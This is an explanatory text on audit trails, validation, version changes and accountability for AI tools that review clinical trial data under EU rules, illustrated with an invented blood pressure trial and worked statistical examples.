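Suppose the sponsor of the invented blood pressure trial has tested its AI tool, trained its reviewers and locked the database. Two years later, an inspector asks how the tool affected the decision to lock. The sponsor can answer only if the records it kept at the time make the decision traceable. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how an AI output contributed to the readiness decision, from the data the tool read to the figures people saw before they signed.

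A sponsor can have traceability, meaning it can trace how an output affected the review, without being able to explain how the model produced that output. Its records might show that version 2.3 of the tool gave participant 118's nausea a score of 0.04, that the event therefore ranked 590th out of 640, and that nobody opened it. Traceability doesn't make the score right, though. If the event's narrative mentioned being "kept on the ward overnight", someone should have reviewed it. A programmed rule is easy to explain, but if no log shows whether it ran on a given record, nobody can tell how it affected the review.

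The sponsor can't recover a missing record of the tool's outputs by running the tool again. The vendor may have retired the old version, and a generative model may not return the same output twice, as Wójcik and colleagues point out. They want trial AI to be "inspection-ready" as well as explainable, which means storing each output when the system produces it.

### What the rules ask of an audit trail

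Section 4.2.2 of E6(R3), as published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), covers metadata for the more critical data. Metadata are the details that give a value its context, such as who entered it and when. Systems should keep the first entry and every later change or deletion, with a reason where appropriate. Nobody should disable the audit trail. Anyone who modifies it, for example to remove a participant's name that a site typed by mistake, has to log and justify the change.

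Systems should also record "workflow actions in addition to direct data entry". The section does not list these actions, but dismissing a flag seems to be one, because it is a review step that changes no data. Under the same section, the sponsor determines which metadata to review and retain. A sponsor could therefore decide to discard its AI logs, but would have to defend that decision to an inspector.

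Under section 4.2.3, audit trail reviews should be planned. Their extent depends on the risk, and the sponsor should adjust it as the trial goes on. For example, if early reviews show that one site answers every AI-drafted query within a minute, the sponsor should review that site's audit trail more often.

The EMA's 2023 guideline on computerised systems explicitly covers AI used in data review. It defines AI broadly, from simple if-then rules to deep learning, and its list of uses includes "data clarification, query processes" and the coding of events. It sets no requirements specific to AI, so an AI tool has to meet the same general expectations as any other system. A future annex may add AI-specific requirements.

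Those general expectations are fairly demanding. The audit trail should capture every change that results from a query, and people should be able to read it for a single data point and export all of it to search for patterns. If the software marks which queries an AI drafted, a sponsor could use the export to count how many values each site changed after those queries. The guideline's definition of an event log includes the firing of edit checks, which is the nearest existing parallel to an AI flag, but the guideline lists event logs among the things that a review "could" include.

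### What the inspector finds

The inspector starts with participant 117's nausea. The table shows this event at each stage of the review. The prompt is the written instructions that the software gives to a language model.

| What happened | What an ordinary trail shows | What it may omit |
|---|---|---|
| The site entered "mild" | Value, user and time | |
| The AI flagged the event | Nothing | The flag, its explanation, and the model and prompt versions |
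| The AI ranked the event third of 640 | Nothing | The list as the reviewer saw it |
| The AI suggested "severe", and the reviewer rejected the suggestion as leading | Nothing | The suggestion and its rejection |
| The AI drafted a query, which the reviewer edited and sent | Final wording, reviewer's name and time | The draft, and the fact that software wrote it |
| The site changed "mild" to "severe" | Old and new values, user, time and reason | Whether the coordinator opened the hospital notes |

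From the ordinary audit trail alone, this looks like a careful data manager noticed a discrepancy and asked a good question about it, so the inspector would have no reason to ask about the AI.

Participant 118's trail is even less informative, because it contains one entry and no later change. The tool may never have processed the event, perhaps because a data feed failed, or it may have processed the event and found nothing. It may also have ranked the event so low that nobody opened it, or raised a flag that a reviewer dismissed. All four histories leave the same trail but call for different remedies. For example, an engineer would need to fix a broken feed, while a wrongly dismissed flag may mean that reviewers have too little time.

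The review tool's own logs may contain some of the missing history. The sponsor has to make sure that it can obtain those logs and that the vendor keeps them for as long as the sponsor must keep the trial's other records.

### A proposed minimum record

Neither E6(R3) nor the 2023 guideline lists what to keep about an AI reviewer. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that an inspector should be able to reconstruct the model version, the data used, the output, who reviewed it, whether they modified or rejected it, the final decision and what entered the trial's documents. Their list covers outputs that somebody saw, so the table below adds the records that nobody saw. The table is a proposal, not a regulatory requirement.

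| What to keep | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Versions of the tool, its underlying model, the prompt and the settings, with dates of use | Which system reviewed this record? |
| Every record processed in each run, including those without a flag, and the value at the time | Did the tool process this record before or after the site changed it? |
| Each flag, explanation, suggested value and draft query, word for word | What did the reviewer see? |
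| The ranked list as displayed, and which records reviewers opened | Which records did nobody read? |
| Each reviewer's action, with name, time and, for critical data, a reason for dismissing a flag | Did a person alter the outcome? |
| AI figures and summaries from the lock meeting, with the results of audits of unflagged records | What did the people who signed rely on? |

Storage is not a major obstacle. If the tool scored all 200,000 values every night for a year, it would produce 73 million entries, which would take up 7.3 gigabytes at 100 bytes each. The explanations and draft queries need more space per item, but there are far fewer of them. The sponsor has to restrict access to these logs because they could reveal treatments to blinded staff.

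Such a record can show that a reviewer had participant 203's narrative open for 26 seconds, but not that the reviewer noticed the word "planned". Only a test with wrong suggestions can show whether approval works as a check.

The record also omits any AI use that the sponsor doesn't know about. Wójcik and colleagues describe a site coordinator who pastes part of a source record into a public chatbot and uses its summary, which leaves out a reason to exclude the patient from the trial. Nobody can later establish which model the coordinator used or what text it received. Wójcik and colleagues think such unapproved use may currently be the most common failure, and they recommend that sites state which AI tools staff may use and with which data, and provide an approved tool for the tasks that tempt people to use a public one. A coordinator could also answer a sponsor's query with a public chatbot,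 and the sponsor's log would show only a quick, well-written reply.

### Validation on this trial's data

Records of a poor tool only help to explain the harm afterwards, so the sponsor has to validate the tool before the trial relies on it. Validation means establishing and documenting that the tool consistently meets its requirements. According to EMA's *Notice to sponsors on validation and qualification of computerised systems* (2026), validation covers a trained user operating the system under defined procedures, while qualification is narrower and covers verifying what the software does.

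Section 4.3.4 of E6(R3) bases the extent of validation on the system's intended use, the importance of the data and the system's potential to affect participants or results. The section covers both the system's standard functions and its configuration for the particular trial. So even an excellent general test report from the vendor isn't enough for the blood pressure trial. The sponsor has to test the tool with this trial's forms, prompt and flag threshold.

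The test data should also resemble the trial's data. Wójcik and colleagues warn that developers tested AI for matching patients to trials mostly on English-language records from a few centres, so its performance may not carry over to local languages and abbreviations. The same worry applies to data review. If 6 of the trial's 20 sites write their narratives in Polish, the sponsor needs to test the tool on Polish narratives from several of those sites.

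Before the first participant joins, the trial has no data, so the sponsor can test the AI tool by transferring records from a similar earlier trial to the new forms and planting errors in them. When 40 participants have completed the trial, people who haven't seen the tool's output can check records against the source for errors, and the sponsor can count how many of those errors the tool also flagged.

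To show with 95 per cent confidence that recall is above 90 per cent, the sponsor would need the tool to find all of 29 known errors (0.9²⁹ is 4.7 per cent), or 45 of 46 if it missed one. At an error rate of 1 per cent, people would have to check about 2,900 records to find 29 errors. At the 0.143 per cent that audits of electronic data capture found, they would have to check about 20,000, which is everything from those 40 participants. The sponsor also needs 29 errors of each type for which it wants separate assurance. Planted errors will therefore have to make up much of the test, despite their weaknesses.

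Generative models complicate testing because their output can vary between runs. A test case under the 2023 guideline includes the software version, the steps and the expected result. That suits a programmed rule, but a model might flag participant 117's record on only 8 runs out of 10. A single test run would probably pass, but the event would still have a one in five chance of going unflagged in the live trial. The sponsor should therefore run each case several times and set a target for the share of runs that succeed.

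The sponsor should also test the tool together with the people who use it. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), written with the FDA, call for assessment of the complete system, including "human-AI interactions". Wójcik and colleagues propose running a pilot alongside the existing process, so that the AI's errors don't harm the trial. They also want the sponsor and site to agree, before testing begins, on the pass mark and on what would make them withdraw the tool.

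### When the model or the protocol changes midway

A trial can last for years, and few AI tools stay the same for that long. Section 4.3.4 requires later changes to be validated according to their risk, taking into account "both previously collected and new data". For an AI reviewer, this means checking how a change affects records the tool has already passed.

Suppose 1 per cent of the trial's 200,000 values are wrong. After the tool has reviewed 120,000 values, the vendor improves its recall from 80 to 95 per cent.

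| | Errors | Missed without a rerun | Missed if the new version rechecks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120,000 values | 1,200 | 240 | 60 |
| Last 80,000 values | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Whole trial | 2,000 | 280 | 100 |

The update improves the tool, but unless the sponsor reruns it on the older data, most of the missed errors will be there, and the current version's recall of 95 per cent won't apply to the whole database. A rerun would raise more false alarms and repeat some flags that reviewers have already dismissed. The sponsor could limit it to critical data, and should keep the old results because they show what people relied on at the time.

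Uneven review over time usually does limited harm to the comparison between treatment groups, because a randomised trial recruits to both groups throughout. This protection fails if the trial changes its allocation ratio midway so that most later participants receive the drug. It also doesn't help with comparisons over time, such as the average change in a group's blood pressure between the first visit and week 12, if different versions of the AI reviewed the two visits.

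The 2023 guideline notes that service providers may release new versions at short notice. It advises sponsors to assess the vendor's release process and not to use new functions until they have validated them or reviewed the vendor's evidence. This advice is hard to follow if the tool calls another company's language model over the internet and that model changes. The sponsor can ask for a contract that fixes the model version. It can also run the tool every week on a set of 200 known errors. If the number found falls from 188 to 150, for example, something has changed, even if the release notes don't mention it.

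Performance can also decline even if the software doesn't change. If ten new sites join from a country with different medical abbreviations, the old test no longer represents the trial. The EMA-FDA principles call this data drift and recommend scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation.

A protocol amendment can change what counts as an error. Suppose an amendment introduces a new severity scale in June, under which a night of intravenous fluids makes nausea severe instead of moderate. If the sponsor updates the AI tool's prompt, the tool will flag events from April that sites graded correctly under the old scale. If the sponsor leaves the prompt alone, the tool will accept incorrect grades from July. Under the 2023 guideline, the sponsor should determine whether a system change applies to all participants or only those the amendment affects.

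Sites may also adopt an amendment on different dates, because section 4.3.5 of E6(R3) allows the updated systems to be released at a site only once that site has the necessary approvals. The tool therefore has to check each event against the protocol version in force at that site on the date of the event.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose the sponsor declares the data ready although 14 hospital admissions are missing from the safety data. The vendor's latest update had stopped the tool from reading long narratives, the sponsor's staff had installed it without testing, and the investigators had signed forms that didn't match their own notes. The vendor, the sponsor and the investigators all contributed to the problem, but they answer for different things.

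The sponsor answers for the readiness decision. Under Regulation (EU) No 536/2014, the EU's law on clinical trials, the sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility for participants' safety and the reliability of the data, even if it delegates all the work. The 2023 guideline applies this to software. A sponsor may rely on a vendor's validation documents if it has examined them in depth and found them adequate, but it remains responsible for the validation.

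The investigator signed for the site's data and so is responsible for the 14 missing admissions. An AI-drafted query doesn't remove that responsibility. If the sponsor sends a query telling a site to change participant 203's correct "mild" to "severe", and the site does so, the investigator is responsible for the entry and the sponsor is responsible for the query.

The vendor is accountable to the sponsor under their contract, which may entitle the sponsor to compensation but doesn't transfer responsibility for the trial to the vendor. A vendor that takes on trial duties by contract is also open to inspection. The AI system is not accountable for its outputs. Wójcik and colleagues observe that under good clinical practice, tasks are delegated to named people, so an AI system is a tool that the person given the task uses.

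Inspectors recently found that some sponsors could not produce adequate validation documents. The EMA warns in its notice that in such cases inspectors may recommend that the agency's medicines committee not use the affected data when it assesses the drug. A sponsor may not use a system if the vendor refuses to share its requirement specifications, allow audits before purchase or give inspectors access, even if many other sponsors use it.

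AI vendors may be tempted to withhold the specifications and test documents requested in the notice, citing trade secrecy. The notice does not mention a model's internal weights, so a vendor can probably comply without handing over the model. Complying is harder when the vendor has built its tool on another company's language model and doesn't hold that company's test records. Under the 2023 guideline, agreements should cover subcontractors, so the sponsor needs to settle access to those records before buying the tool.

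The contract should also specify what the vendor must report immediately. Sponsors have seven days to tell EU authorities about a serious breach, and if a vendor takes a month to mention a faulty update, the sponsor has to explain the delay.

### Which texts bind a sponsor

The EU texts have different legal force, and several are unfinished.

| Text | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 | In force | Law |
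| E6(R3), Annex 1 | In effect in the EU since July 2025 | Guidance, but EU law requires trials to follow the principles of good clinical practice |
| EMA guideline on computerised systems | In effect since 2023 | Guidance on meeting the law and E6 |
| EMA-FDA principles on AI | Published January 2026 | Not binding |
| Good clinical practice annex on computerised systems | In preparation; in June 2026 the EMA expected a mature draft late in the year | Future guidance |
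| Guidance on AI in clinical development | Scoping and drafting in June 2026; completion planned for 2027 | Future guidance |
| European Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025; under negotiation in June 2026 | Not yet law |

In *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, the law firm Osborne Clarke expects the non-binding EMA-FDA principles to shape what regulators ask of companies. The principles are too general to settle a dispute about data review. For example, they call for a clear context of use and traceable documentation but don't specify whether a sponsor must keep rejected AI suggestions.

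The annex on computerised systems could settle such questions, since the 2023 guideline left AI requirements to a later annex. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on 16 June give an expected date for the draft annex but no detail of its contents. They also mention a workshop on AI in clinical development in early 2027. A concept paper for public consultation will precede formal guidance on AI in clinical development. It was still in preparation on 2 June, according to the notes of a meeting with industry published by the EMA (2026). ICT&health's *Europe seeks common ground on AI in drug regulation* reported that a further meeting on 5 October was a forum for discussion and introduced no binding requirements.

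The Biotech Act would have the EMA develop guidance on AI across a medicine's life cycle, and one of its articles concerns AI in clinical trials. Annex 22 of the manufacturing rules is separate and covers AI in making medicines. The EMA (2026) reported that Annex 22 was under revision in February 2026 after about 1,300 public comments.

Wójcik and colleagues conclude that most AI used to run trials falls within the EU's general AI Act but outside its high-risk category, which leaves mainly the duties to ensure that staff understand AI and to tell people when they are dealing with it. They make an exception for AI that evaluates the performance of site staff. A tool that searches audit trails for odd patterns might come close to this exception if the sponsor used it to score individual coordinators.

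The US rules on electronic records and signatures (21 CFR Part 11) are binding, unlike the FDA's draft guidance on AI. They apply to records that sponsors rely on in clinical investigations.

### When a fault comes to light after lock

Suppose that three weeks after database lock, the vendor reports a fault in version 2.4. The tool, which reviewers had relied on to find wrong readings, had skipped any blood pressure that a site entered with a comment attached. The sponsor first has to work out which data the fault affected. With the proposed log of processed records, it can identify the 60 skipped readings among the 400 taken at week 12. Without the log, it would have to treat all 400 as unreviewed. Checking 60 readings against the nurses' notes would take about 5 hours, compared with about 33 hours for all 400.

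If the trial is still blinded, the next steps are fairly simple. Sites compare the 60 readings with their notes. If any are wrong, the sponsor authorises someone to unlock the database for those fields only. The sites correct them, the investigators sign again, and the team relocks the database. The sponsor should also check what else version 2.4 skipped, such as adverse events with comments.

Under section 3.16.2(e) of E6(R3), changes to the data after unblinding should occur only in exceptional circumstances, such as a discrepancy that the sponsor must resolve for the results to be reliable. An error in the primary outcome could qualify, unlike a misspelt vitamin brand. The sponsor must document and justify each change, the investigator must authorise it, and the audit trail must record it. The clinical trial report must disclose the changes, along with any departure from the planned analysis.

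People who don't know who received which treatment should still check all 60 readings, whichever group they come from. Suppose they find notes for 50 of the readings and discover that 4 of those were recorded 30 mmHg too low, three in the drug group and one in the placebo group. Correcting the errors raises the drug group's average by 0.45 mmHg and the placebo group's by 0.15, so the difference shrinks from 3 to 2.7 mmHg and the p-value rises from about 0.01 to 0.02.

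That leaves 10 readings without notes. A sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions, can test whether errors in them would change the conclusion. The result would remain statistically significant if two of the 10 were wrong by 30 mmHg in the drug's favour, but with three such errors the difference would fall to 2.25 mmHg and the p-value would rise to about 0.06. At the error rate found in the 50 checked readings (4 wrong, or 8 per cent), the chance of three or more errors among the other 10 is about 4 per cent, and the chance that they all favour the drug is lower still. The sponsor can reasonably stand by the result, and should publish the calculation with it. Dropping all 60 readings would be cruder, because it would discard 46 that the notes confirmed and raise the standard error from 1.20 to about 1.30 mmHg if the 60 were split evenly between the groups.

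The sponsor may also have to tell regulators. Section 3.16.1(w) of E6(R3) calls for procedures to report incidents with a significant impact on the trial data, and the seven-day limit applies if the fault amounts to a serious breach. If an application for approval is already under review, the assessors are working from the uncorrected figures.

Knowledge of the result can also bias which faults a sponsor looks for. A company whose drug narrowly failed has much more reason to search its AI logs for skipped readings than one whose drug narrowly succeeded. If both correct only the faults they find, published results will be biased in favour of the drugs, even if every correction is accurate. The sponsor can reduce this bias by deciding before unblinding which events will trigger a recheck, such as a vendor's fault notice or a drop in the weekly test score, and by carrying out the recheck whatever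 the trial's result.
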